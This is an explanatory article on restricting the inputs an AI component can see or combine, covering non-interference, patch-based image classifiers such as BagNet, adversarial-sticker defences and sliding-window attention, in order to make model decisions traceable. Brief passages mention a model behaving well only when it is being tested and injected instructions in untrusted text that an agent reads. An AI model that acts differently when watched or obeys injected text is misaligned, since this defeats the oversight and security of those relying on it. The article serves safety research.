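# Restricting what an AI model can see or combine, so that people can follow its decisions

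## What it means to restrict a model's view, and why it might make a model safer

Some AI researchers try to make models safer through restrictions, which are deliberate limits on which inputs a component can access or which pieces of information it can combine. A component is any part of a system that takes inputs and produces an output, such as one layer of a neural network, one call to a language model, or a person who answers one piece of a larger question. Restrictions are meant to increase legibility, the degree to which a person can correctly say which inputs and steps produced an output. They usually cause some capability loss, meaning that the system performs worse, runs slower or needs more computing power than an unrestricted system of comparable size and training.

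### The parts of a model

A neural network consists of layers of simple numerical units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes a number on. An algorithm, not a person, sets the weights. During training, it runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

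A language model is a neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models use attention, which lets the network draw on other tokens as it processes each one and give some more influence than others. The context is all the text a model receives when it produces an output. Many recent models write out some working, called the chain of thought, before the final answer. An agent is a model with extra software, such as a memory store and a web browser, that lets it pursue a goal over many steps.

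In an unrestricted network, almost anything can affect almost anything else. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, argue that this makes image classifiers hard to understand. The effect of one part of an image on a unit inside the network depends on many other parts of the image, and that unit's effect on later layers depends on many other units. So no part of the image makes a fixed contribution to the network's decision.

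### Limits on seeing and limits on combining

An examiner who marks anonymous exam scripts is limited in what she can see. She doesn't have the student's name, but she can combine everything on the page however she likes.

A licensing office that adds up penalty points is limited in how it can combine a driver's offenses. The clerk sees the driver's whole record but can only add the points for each offense, so a driver who speeds and runs a red light gets no extra points for having done both.

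AI systems can be limited in what they see and in how they combine it. Factored cognition, which splits a large question among workers who each get only a part, mainly limits what each worker sees. Bag-of-features image classifiers use both limits, because they score each small patch of a picture separately and then just average the scores.

The two limits support different claims. With anonymous marking, the examiner can say that the name did not affect the mark. She can't say how much a single paragraph of the essay added to the mark, because its worth to her may depend on the paragraph before it. Under the points rule, she could say that a particular offence added three points, whatever else the record contains.

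### The core guarantee

Write *x* for the full list of inputs and *f*(*x*) for the component's output. If the component reads only the inputs in a set *S*, then

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x′*) whenever *x* and *x′* agree on *S*.

Suppose a lender knows each applicant's income, existing debt and postcode, but passes only the income and debt to the component that decides.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Postcode (hidden) | Decision |
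| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40,000 | 5,000 | North side | Approve |
| B | 40,000 | 5,000 | South side | Must match A |
| C | 40,000 | 25,000 | North side | May differ from A |

B's decision has to match A's, and we can know this without understanding *f*, whether the component is a one-line rule or a network with a billion weights. If the component samples its output at random, as language models usually do, each possible output must have the same probability for A and B.

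Computer security researchers call this property non-interference. A component has it if changing a hidden input cannot change the component's output while its permitted inputs stay the same. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, credits the idea to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer and gives a precise test for it. The test compares two runs of a machine, one on a full sequence of user actions and one on the same sequence after deleting ("purging") every action by users who are not supposed to influence a given observer. The machine is secure if the observer's next output is identical in both runs, for every possible sequence. Rushby prefers this to the older practice of defining security through access rules, because a plainly insecure system can easily satisfy the letter of an access rule. The purge test concerns only what the observer can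 learn, whatever mechanism enforces the restriction.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. It describes a small programming language for agents in which every piece of data has a label, and the labels have an order. The language guarantees that only inputs at a result's own label or lower can influence that result.

Telling a model to ignore something does not guarantee that it will. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, makes this point about untrusted text, such as a web page that an agent has fetched. A developer can mark the text as untrusted in plain language, but the model still computes its next token from the whole sequence, including that text. Likewise, if the lender feeds in the postcode with a note saying "do not use this", the postcode can still affect the decision.

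Even with the right wiring, the guarantee is narrower than it may look.

- Income may differ between the north side and the south side. Approval rates can then differ between the two as well, although the postcode never reaches the component.
- Another component may have read the postcode and written something derived from it into a permitted field, say a "regional risk band". This is leakage: information reaches a component by a route the restriction was meant to close.
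- The equation covers a component whose weights are already fixed. If past loan officers used postcodes, and the lender trained the component on their decisions, the postcodes have had some influence on the weights.
- *S* is an upper bound. A component that can read the applicant's debt may still ignore it.

Sometimes a builder wants information to get through, but only by approved routes. Rushby's standard case is an encryption device in which message bodies must pass through the cipher and headers through a bypass, and nothing may cross from the private side to the public side any other way. Several restrictions on AI models work similarly, requiring information to pass through a layer of named concepts or a page of readable text. Rushby adds in a footnote that specifying what the cipher and the bypass must do is a separate problem. Likewise, forcing a model's information through one channel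 establishes which route it took but not what the channel carried.

### The safety argument and its weak step

The argument from restriction to safety goes roughly like this:

1. A restriction leaves fewer inputs and routes that could have caused a given output.
2. With few candidates, a person can work out which of them did cause it.
3. A person who knows the causes can more easily catch a mistake, or a sign of bad intent in the system.

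Knowing what a model based its prediction on seems to help people catch mistakes in at least some cases. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) describes researchers who found that their X-ray network was picking up on the word "portable" in the images. The word described the X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Someone who knows that the evidence came from a printed label has enough reason to distrust the prediction, even if they have no idea how the network processed the letters.

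Fewer inputs also mean fewer chances for a clerk to type one wrong. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes more than 130 factors. Rudin points out that if 1% of entries were wrong, over half the forms would contain a mistake. With three entries per form, about 3% would.

The weak step in the argument is from few causes to a traceable output, because a component can have few inputs and still be opaque. Twenty yes-or-no inputs allow 1,048,576 combinations, and a neural network can treat each one differently. Brendel and Bethge limit the term "interpretability" to how their classifier combines evidence from different patches. A deep network still scores each patch, and the restriction doesn't explain how it does so.

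Part of the argument survives even if tracing fails. A component can't act on information it never gets. If nothing in *S* distinguishes a safety test from real use, the component cannot behave well only when someone is testing it. (In practice the permitted inputs often contain hints, so that "if" carries a lot of weight.)

### Three things a person might be able to read

"Legible" can mean that a person knows where the evidence came from, what steps the system took, or why it took each step. For the lender, the evidence comes from income and debt. The system might subtract a multiple of the debt from the income and compare the result with a threshold. A person could know these steps without knowing why the system uses that multiple and that threshold. The reason may lie in the training data or in someone's business plan.

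A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier. People often mistake it for an explanation of the classifier's decision. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which pixels mattered but not what the network did with them.

Restricting what a model can see helps people identify the sources of its decisions. A chain of thought shows the steps behind an answer only if the written steps are the ones that produced it, and ordinary training does not ensure that they are. The reasons for a decision are the hardest to get. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) aims to let users find out which parts of the input mattered, which ideas inside the model drove the output, and which training data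 the output resembles. The link to training data comes closest to a reason, but the paper defines it as similarity and does not claim that those examples caused the output.

### Restricting a model versus explaining it afterwards

The usual alternative is to leave the model unrestricted and explain it after it is built. Such an explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the original. Rudin objects that it cannot be fully faithful, because a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. The explanation is therefore wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which ones.

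Two models can also give similar outputs without using the same method. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use no information about race beyond what it gets from age and criminal history. COMPAS could therefore satisfy non-interference with respect to race and still give different racial groups different scores.

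Rudin's objection is strong against imitation models but weaker against explanations in general, because an explanation can leave out nearly everything about a model and still be true. For example, "the postcode had no effect" is true of the lender's model, though it describes little of how the model works. With an unrestricted model, it is rarely easy to establish such a statement for every possible applicant.

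Madsen and colleagues review the common tools and find a similar weakness in each. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a network's internal values, can show that some information is present there but not that the network uses it. Researchers also blank out an input to see what changes, but the model may never have encountered blanks in training, so the result may reflect how it handles unfamiliar inputs. Madsen and colleagues propose blanking out tokens throughout training so that missing tokens are no longer unusual.

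After-the-fact methods do have one large advantage, which is that they work on models that already exist and cost those models no accuracy.

### What a restriction might cost

Rudin calls it a myth that an interpretable model must be less accurate. The claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and prior arrests. Once such data is sensibly prepared, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for a black box plus an explanation, and an interpretable model did just as well. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the performance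 of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results let the team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults helped far more than changing the algorithm.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect this elsewhere. Many models usually fit limited data about equally well, and a large enough collection of good models probably includes one that people can understand. Rudin presents this as a conjecture. Even if such a model exists, finding it can take difficult computation and a lot of expert time.

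*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, suggests the opposite. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that building human knowledge into a system helps in the short run, then plateaus, and finally loses to general methods that use more computation. In 1997, a program using massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same pattern followed in Go about 20 years later, and it also occurred in speech recognition and computer vision. Many restrictions encode someone's idea of how a problem ought to divide into parts, so on Sutton's view the capability lost to them should grow as computing power does.

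Rudin and Sutton disagree less than it seems. Rudin's best cases have a handful of meaningful columns, while Sutton's have raw sound, raw pixels or enormous game trees. Sutton is also arguing about how to get the most capable system, and a builder who restricts a model may knowingly accept a weaker one. One of Sutton's own examples even supports restricting what a model sees, since it includes a limit that survived because it helped. He notes that modern vision networks kept convolution, in which each unit reads only a small neighbourhood of the layer below.

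Sutton's expectation has been the common one for language models. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that models with transparency built into their architecture typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, adds that most of them have been tested only at small or moderate scale.

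Newer evidence from Madsen and colleagues suggests that the penalty does not grow with computing power. They trained models with and without a module that routes predictions through human-readable concepts, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that the module reduced performance by a small, fixed amount. Their eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. But this is a light restriction. The module holds 4% of the parameters and sits on top of an ordinary network, part of each prediction can bypass the concepts, and the team does not claim that people can understand the whole model. A more extensive restriction could still carry the growing penalty that Sutton described.

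### A procedure for builders

Since the drawbacks of restriction vary this much, a builder has to assess them for each case, starting with the claim that the restriction should support. That claim should be specific enough for a tester to refute, such as "With its weights fixed, the approval component gives the same output whatever the postcode", whereas "The model is interpretable" is too vague to test. It should specify whether it concerns sources, steps or reasons, and how much error it tolerates. Madsen and colleagues, for instance, require an explanation to predict the change in an output to within a stated amount of the change they observe. A claim in this form can also go into a safety case, which is a developer's structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting.

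The builder then chooses the restriction that fits the claim. If the claim is that some input has no effect, the component must not receive that input. If the claim is about how much each input contributed, the builder has to limit how the component combines them. Both restrictions should be built into the system's design, because instructing the model to follow them doesn't guarantee that it will.

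Measuring how much a restriction reduces performance requires comparing the restricted system with an unrestricted one of similar size, with the same data and training. Rudin mocks the idea of comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and blaming interpretability for the gap. Repeating the comparison at several sizes is worthwhile because Sutton's prediction is about a trend, which a single measurement can't show.

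To test for leakage, the tester changes the hidden input, holds the permitted inputs fixed and checks whether the output changes. The tester runs the whole system, because a field like the "regional risk band" could carry information about the postcode into the model. One repeatable change in the output disproves the claim that the hidden input has no effect. A thousand trials without a change are encouraging, but they can't prove a guarantee that covers every possible input, which can only be established by examining how data flows through the system.

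## Restricting an image classifier to small patches

Data flow is easiest to check in image classifiers, because a builder can calculate from the layer sizes which pixels can affect a given unit. The standard example is BagNet, Brendel and Bethge's bag-of-features classifier.

### How much of the picture reaches a unit

In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from a small square of the layer below. The region of the image that can affect a unit is its receptive field. With 3×3 squares, a first-layer unit has a receptive field 3 pixels across. A second-layer unit takes input from a 3×3 square of first-layer units, whose receptive fields overlap, so its own is 5 pixels across. A third-layer unit's is 7 pixels across.

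Each output of a 1×1 layer depends on only one position in the layer below, so the layer can transform the numbers at that position but can't bring in new pixels.

| Layers, from the bottom up | Field after layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3×3, 3×3, 3×3 | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 7 pixels |
| 3×3, 1×1, 1×1 | 3 pixels | 3 pixels | 3 pixels |

A designer can therefore make a network deep while keeping its receptive field narrow.

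Most networks also skip positions from one layer to the next, and the size of the skip is the stride. *Lightweight Multi-Scale Feature Extraction with Fully Connected LMF Layer* (2025) gives a rule that accounts for stride and works down from the top layer. A region *n* units across in one layer corresponds to *k* + (*n* − 1) × *d* units in the layer below, where *k* is the width of the square that each unit reads and *d* is the stride. Strides make receptive fields grow quickly. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) report a receptive field of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, a standard image network. Its input pictures are usually 224 pixels across, so each of its final units can depend on the whole picture.

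The pixels in a receptive field don't all have the same influence. In the stack of three 3×3 layers, the middle pixel of a row can affect the top unit through seven routes, and the pixel at either end through only one. The receptive field is an upper limit on which pixels matter, like the set *S* in the lender's case.

Training changes the network's weights but not its connections, so it can't enlarge the patch of the image that each unit responds to. A builder should still check for any layer that computes something over the whole image, such as its average brightness, because that would let pixels outside the patch affect the unit's output.

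### From patch scores to a decision

Brendel and Bethge built BagNet by replacing most of the 3×3 layers in ResNet-50 with 1×1 layers. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), which uses a BagNet inside a larger medical model, describes the layout of the 33-pixel version. This version replaces ResNet-50's opening 7×7 layer with a 1×1 layer and a 3×3 layer, and keeps a 3×3 layer in only the first block of each of the four main stages. Together with the strides, the five 3×3 layers widen the receptive field to 3, 5, 9, 17 and finally 33 pixels. Replacing the last of them with a 1×1 layer gives the 17-pixel version, and replacing the last two gives the 9-pixel version.

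The network then classifies a picture as follows:

1. It converts each patch into 2,048 numbers.
2. A linear classifier, which is just a weighted sum, turns those numbers into one score per class. ImageNet, the usual test collection, has 1,000 classes.
3. For each class, the network averages the scores of all the patches.
4. A final formula (softmax) turns the averages into probabilities.

The patches overlap. In the 17-pixel version, a new patch starts every 8 pixels, which makes a 26×26 grid of 676 patches. The network's receptive fields are narrow, so it can score all the patches in one pass without cutting up the image.

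The name comes from the older bag-of-words model, which describes a document by how often each word occurs and ignores word order. Before deep learning, many of the best image classifiers did the same with small pieces of images.

### What a sum of patch scores can't do

Let ℓ(*x*) be the averaged score of picture *x* for some class, and let δ₁, δ₂ and so on be changes to separate parts of the picture. If the changes are more than one patch width apart, then

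ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x* + Σδᵢ) = Σ [ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x* + δᵢ)].

In words, the effect of making all the changes together equals the sum of their separate effects. This follows from the design. No patch contains pixels from two of the changes, so each change alters its own group of patch scores, and the average simply adds the groups up. As under the penalty-points rule, a person can say that a certain patch added 0.4 to the score for "bicycle". (This is true of the scores but not of the final probabilities, which also depend on how the other classes did.)

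For the same reason, the classifier's decision does not depend on how parts fit together. In Brendel and Bethge's example, a picture containing only five unconnected wheels would provide more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

Some questions are completely out of reach. Suppose a factory wants to flag any part that has exactly one of two marks, one at the top left and the other at the bottom right, too far apart to fit in one patch. Write *s*(0) for the score with neither mark, *s*(A) and *s*(B) for the scores with one mark, and *s*(AB) for the score with both. Additivity requires

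*s*(AB) + *s*(0) = *s*(A) + *s*(B).

To flag the correct parts, the classifier needs *s*(A) and *s*(B) above some threshold and *s*(0) and *s*(AB) below it. But then the right side of the equation, *s*(A) + *s*(B), would be larger than the left side, *s*(0) + *s*(AB). So no patch network can flag the correct parts, regardless of its size or training time.

The designer can get around this limit by using three classes ("neither", "one" and "both") and taking whichever scores highest. With *n* marks present, scores of 1 − 2*n*, 0 and 2*n* − 3 always give the right answer, because picking the highest score does some of the combining that the average cannot. So the limit applies to a single score with a threshold, or to a choice between two classes. A designer who knows in advance which combination matters can sometimes avoid it.

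### The loss of accuracy and speed

Classifying ImageNet images turned out to require surprisingly little combining of information from different patches. The usual measure in 2019 was top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the model's five best guesses. BagNet scored 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. With 33-pixel patches it reached 87.6%, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16, a popular network without the patch restriction. Older bag-of-features methods had reached at most about 75%.

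Counting only the first guess makes the loss look much larger. Xiang and colleagues measured 56.5% for the 17-pixel BagNet and 76.1% for ResNet-50.

In Brendel and Bethge's test, BagNet also ran more slowly than ResNet-50, at about 155 images a second against 570, because it shrinks the image less as it passes through the layers and so has more positions to process. Xiang and colleagues found almost no difference, with 12.1 milliseconds per image for BagNet and 11.8 for ResNet-50. The two tests are hard to compare. Brendel and Bethge processed images in batches of 64, while a graphics processor that handles images one at a time may be idle much of the time, which would hide BagNet's extra work. The first result is probably the better guide for processing images in bulk.

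People can look up which patches led BagNet to make a mistake. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because photos of tench tend to show someone holding the fish up like a trophy. It identified book jackets by their lettering, which led it to confuse them with T-shirts and websites. BagNet labelled one picture of a cleaver a Granny Smith apple because of some green cucumber at the top, and the highest-scoring patches did look like the edge of an apple.

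Brendel and Bethge suspected that the restricted network came so close to VGG-16 because VGG-16 was also mostly adding up local evidence. To check this with the additivity equation, they blanked out separate squares covering about a quarter of each picture, first one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the individual effects with the combined effect. In VGG-16, parts of the picture more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Scrambling the pictures into textures that kept the local detail but destroyed the overall shapes only reduced VGG-16's top-5 accuracy from 90.1% to 79.4%. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts, which suggests that the restriction loses more accuracy as unrestricted networks improve.

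The accuracy gap was still moderate in a recent test on a small network. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) used a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and uses attention to pass information between them across the whole picture. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the ordinary version's first guess was right for 78.2% of pictures. A version without attention, which classified each patch separately and averaged the results, was right for 69.2%. The patches in a single picture were often assigned to more than 50 different classes, but the average still gave the right answer most of the time.

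Murphy then let the patches exchange messages again, but penalised each message during training in proportion to its estimated information, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Exchanging about one nat for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two points, and exchanging one nat per patch added roughly two more.

Under the heaviest penalty on messages between patches, only one of the network's 36 attention heads, the units that carry these messages, stayed in use. Its signal seemed to indicate that similar patches occurred elsewhere in the picture. Murphy tested this by pasting 4, 16 and then 64 copies of a patch into the picture, and the signal grew each time. Allowing a little combining is a useful compromise for a builder, who can then study what the patches exchange. But this quickly gets difficult, because all 36 heads were active in the versions that came near full accuracy.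 Murphy describes a wide gap between those networks and the ones simple enough to interpret.

### Protection against adversarial stickers

A narrow receptive field also helps defend against adversarial patches, which are small images, such as printed stickers, that attackers design to make a classifier fail. When Xiang and colleagues let an attacker alter 3% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture, ResNet-50 misclassified 99.9% of the pictures. Each of its final units can depend on the whole picture, so a sticker anywhere can affect all of them.

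With small patches, the defender can count the damage in advance. Let the sticker be *p* pixels wide, the receptive field *r* pixels and the distance between neighbouring fields *s* pixels. Along one direction, there are *p* + *r* − 1 positions at which a field overlaps the sticker by at least one pixel. Only one position in every *s* has a field, so the sticker affects at most

*w* = ⌈(*p* + *r* − 1) / *s*⌉

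scores in that direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 32-pixel sticker covers about 2% of a 224-pixel picture. With 17-pixel fields spaced 8 pixels apart, *w* = (32 + 17 − 1) / 8 = 6. The sticker can therefore change at most 6×6 = 36 of the 676 scores, or about 5%. With 33-pixel fields it could change 64.

This isn't enough if the classifier averages the scores, because nothing limits the size of a single score. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 points on each of the 640 scores that the sticker can't reach, a total lead of 1,280. The attacker wins by making each of the other 36 scores favour a wrong class by 36 points. Real attacks work much like this. Xiang and colleagues found that stickers produced extremely large scores for the wrong class.

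PatchGuard therefore changes the last step. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero, finds the 6×6 window with the most evidence for that class, deletes that window and adds up what remains. Suppose a wrong class has evidence *t* outside the sticker's window and the attacker adds *e* inside it. PatchGuard deletes the window with the most evidence, which must contain at least *e*, so the class is left with no more than *t*, however large *e* is.

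The defender can also work out the worst case for the correct class, in which the attacker wipes out its evidence under the sticker and the defence then deletes another good window. If the correct class still wins for every possible sticker position, the defence will always classify that picture correctly, whatever the attacker prints. Provable accuracy is the share of test pictures that pass this check. Clean accuracy is the share classified correctly with no sticker.

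| Test set | Sticker size | ResNet-50, clean | PatchGuard, clean | PatchGuard, provable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNette (10 easy classes) | 2% | 99.6% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes, tiny pictures) | 2.4% | 97.0% | 83.9% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 2% | 76.1% | 54.6% | 26.0% |

Xiang and colleagues raised BagNet's provable accuracy on ImageNet from 13.3% to 26.0%, without lowering clean accuracy, by masking out its strongest window of evidence for the correct class during training. The limit of 36 scores applied with or without this masking, but it was of little use until the network learned to spread its evidence across more windows.

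Deleting the strongest window makes the score no longer additive, because a patch now counts only if it lies outside that window. A person can still see which window the defence removed, but can't give each patch a fixed number of points.

If security is the only goal, newer defences now work much better than small receptive fields. They run an unrestricted network many times, covering a different block of the picture each time, and place the blocks so that any sticker is fully hidden in some of the runs. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared such defences on ImageNet with a 2% sticker. PatchCleanser, a masking defence from 2022, reached 62.1% provable accuracy and CertMask reached 75.5%, both with clean accuracy of about 84%. PatchGuard's provable accuracy was 26.0%.

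Masking also restricts what the network can access, because a hidden sticker can't affect its answer on that run. But the network can still combine everything else in the picture, so people can't tell which patches produced the answer.

Masking also has drawbacks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign images with two ordinary networks, which misread the signs when part of the picture was covered. Training on masked pictures raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The evaluation took 666 runs of the network per image. Research on these defences still includes models with narrow fields. *MRCert* (2026) compares its method with two earlier defences that both run on a vision transformer with a small receptive field.

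### A test with eye doctors

The early signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, are tiny spots and bleeds on the retina. These usually fit inside a 33-pixel patch, so BagNet suits the disease unusually well. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a version they call a sparse BagNet. Training penalizes the total size of the patch scores, which pushes most of them towards zero and leaves a few that stand out.

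| On 6,956 test images | Sparse BagNet | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | .906 | .914 |
| AUC | .904 | .935 |
| Share of diseased eyes detected | .709 | .765 |
| Share of healthy eyes cleared | .977 | .967 |

The difference in accuracy is small, but about 74% of the eyes were healthy, so a model could be about 74% accurate by calling every eye healthy. The loss is clearer in AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one) and in the share of diseased eyes that each model found. On ten datasets from other sources, the sparse BagNet was more accurate than ResNet-50 on five and less accurate on five.

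The regions highlighted by the sparse BagNet contained lesions much more often than those highlighted by ResNet-50 with guided backpropagation, an after-the-fact method for highlighting important pixels. Three ophthalmologists marked the lesions on 65 images, and the researchers checked what share of the highest-scoring regions contained a marked lesion. For the sparse BagNet, this share was .960 according to the paper's text and .941 according to its table, compared with .656 for ResNet-50 with guided backpropagation. On five outside datasets with marked lesions, the sparse BagNet scored between .656 and .965, while guided backpropagation never scored above .336. The measure doesn't count lesions that the model failed to highlight, so it can't show whether the model highlighted them all.

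Six ophthalmologists then judged retinal images under three conditions. Three of the six were authors of the paper, the same three who had marked the lesions.

| Help given to the readers | Accuracy | Accuracy on mild disease | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | .611 | .483 | 15.2 |
| The model's prediction and confidence | .758 | .617 | 15.9 |
| The same, plus boxes around the strongest patches | .786 | .733 | 11.7 |

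The prediction accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The boxes added a little more, but the difference between .758 and .786 is well within the uncertainty, and so is the difference on mild disease (*p* = 0.13). The boxes did clearly save time, about four seconds per image compared with the prediction alone.

The researchers chose the images so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them. Readers who saw its prediction did about as well as the model alone.

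The images that the model got wrong matter most for safety, because legibility is supposed to help people catch mistakes. On those images, the boxes had no detectable effect on doctors' accuracy, so the trial offers no evidence that the explanations helped doctors overrule the model. But with only 15 such images and six doctors (90 judgements per condition), the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

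Djoumessi and colleagues also report that on the images the model got right, the boxes improved accuracy over the bare prediction (*p* < 0.0001). This is hard to reconcile with their other results. The overall gain was about 10 judgements out of 360, which is too few for such a strong effect unless accuracy dropped sharply on the remaining images. They found no such drop.

### When the evidence is larger than a patch

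Djoumessi and colleagues warn that their model may explain advanced retinopathy poorly, because lesions can then cover large parts of the retina. A patch inside a large lesion shows only a fragment of it, which may be unrecognizable. If the diagnosis depends on the lesion's outline or its position relative to something else, no single patch contains the evidence, and averaging across patches can't recover it.

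Another eye disease, age-related macular degeneration, shows the effect. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens, 2025) compared networks on grading the severity of both diseases. BagNet matched ResNet-50 on retinopathy (.859 against .857) but scored lower on macular degeneration (.745 against .782), where lesions tend to be larger.

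To address this, they add an attention layer between BagNet and the final scores, so that each patch's score can also depend on other patches. This raised accuracy on macular degeneration to .768 and made almost no difference on retinopathy (.860). It also nearly quadrupled the number of weights, from 16 million to 63 million.

The hybrid still averages a map of local scores, and a person can still see how much each position contributed. But the score at a position may now depend partly on pixels well outside its 33-pixel patch. The hybrid therefore loses the small receptive field's guarantee that changing a distant part of the picture won't affect that score.

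In practice the maps may still point to the right places. With the sparsity penalty, the hybrid located retinopathy lesions more precisely than plain BagNet did on a set of 81 annotated images. That is good evidence about those images, but a builder who relies on it is depending on a test result instead of a property of the design. The myopathy model that runs a BagNet beside a second branch with a wide view involves a similar trade-off, because its combined prediction no longer depends only on small patches.

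### The network inside the patch

Even in plain BagNet, the scoring of each patch stays opaque. A deep network computes each score from the 3,267 numbers in a 33×33 colour patch. To interpret the scores, as in the tench example, people look at the highest-scoring patches and guess what they have in common. "Fingers" is one such guess, and the network might instead be responding to skin colour or a particular kind of edge.

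Most of the recognition also seems to happen inside the patch. When Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score with a yes or no, top-5 accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points with the best cut-off. The step that people can follow, combining the patch scores, is then little more than counting votes.

In *This actually looks like that*, Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024) tried to make the patch scores easier to understand. Their Proto-BagNet learns ten example patches from the training images, five for healthy eyes and five for eyes with drusen, which are small deposits under the retina. It scores a new image by how closely the image's patches resemble these examples. An ophthalmologist who saw the five drusen examples without context could describe each one, for instance as "typical drusen".

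The researchers also hid everything in the test images except the patches that best matched the examples, and the model's performance barely changed, so its decisions did depend on those patches. Accuracy was .968, against .988 for an ordinary BagNet and .994 for ResNet-50, on a task that the researchers consider solved.

A doctor using Proto-BagNet can see which example a patch matched, but the deep network still determines what counts as a match. Brendel and Bethge had already objected to this kind of design in 2019, arguing that two images can have similar internal numbers without sharing any feature a person would recognise.

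## Restricting how far a language model's attention reaches

A builder can also give a language model a narrow receptive field by limiting how many earlier tokens each token can draw on. Researchers call this sliding-window attention, and many current models use it in some or most of their layers. It is a much weaker restriction than BagNet's small patches, because a language model's receptive field grows with every layer, while BagNet's was designed not to grow much with depth. Most language models with windows also have some layers without one.

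### A window of three tokens

The text "Maria left the book with her" has six tokens if each word counts as one. The model stores a list of numbers for each token and updates the list at every layer. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each list. To update "her", it compares the query of "her" with the key of every token up to and including "her", turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. It then adds this average to the numbers stored for "her". A token's update never uses later tokens, so the update to "Maria" uses only "Maria" itself.

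The attention window is the stretch of text that a token can draw on directly within one layer. With full attention, the window for "her" is all six words. A sliding window of three tokens, counting "her" itself, covers only "book with her".

A second layer extends this reach. In the first layer, "book" took in information from "left" and "the", so in the second layer "her" can get that information from "book", even though neither word is in the window for "her".

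| Layers with a three-token window | Words that can affect "her" |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | book, with, her |
| 2 | left, the, book, with, her |
| 3 | all six |

Changing "Maria" to "Peter" can't change anything a two-layer model computes at "her", including its prediction of the next word, but it can in a three-layer model. As with BagNet, this limit comes from the architecture, so training can't remove it.

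### The maximum reach

Let *W* be the window size and *L* the number of layers. A window of *W* tokens includes the token itself, so one layer reaches *W* − 1 tokens back. Now suppose that *L* − 1 layers reach (*L* − 1)(*W* − 1) tokens back. The next layer draws on tokens up to *W* − 1 back, and each of those already has that reach, so the total distance is *L*(*W* − 1). Counting the token itself,

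maximum reach = *L*(*W* − 1) + 1 tokens.

*LT2* (2026) proves the same formula for a single layer that the model runs repeatedly. Papers often round the formula to *L* × *W*, which is close enough for most purposes. But a tester who wants to change a token just outside the limit needs the exact figure.

With a 1,024-token window and 26 layers, the reach is 26 × 1,023 + 1 = 26,599 tokens, or roughly 20,000 English words. Most prompts are shorter than that, so the window excludes none of their text. Preventing any influence from text more than 4,000 tokens back in a 26-layer model would require a window of at most 154 tokens.

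One full-attention layer anywhere in the stack removes the limit. Each token's window includes the token itself, so the layers below can keep information about "Maria" at the position of "Maria". The full-attention layer can then move that information to "her" in one step, and the layers above can keep it there.

### How far influence usually goes

The formula gives how far information could travel, but in practice distant text has much less influence than the formula might suggest. In MIT Han Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* (2025), Guangxuan Xiao argued that the useful reach of a stack of windows is only about the size of one window, however many layers there are. Xiao attributed this to dilution and to the residual connection, which adds each layer's output to the numbers already there.

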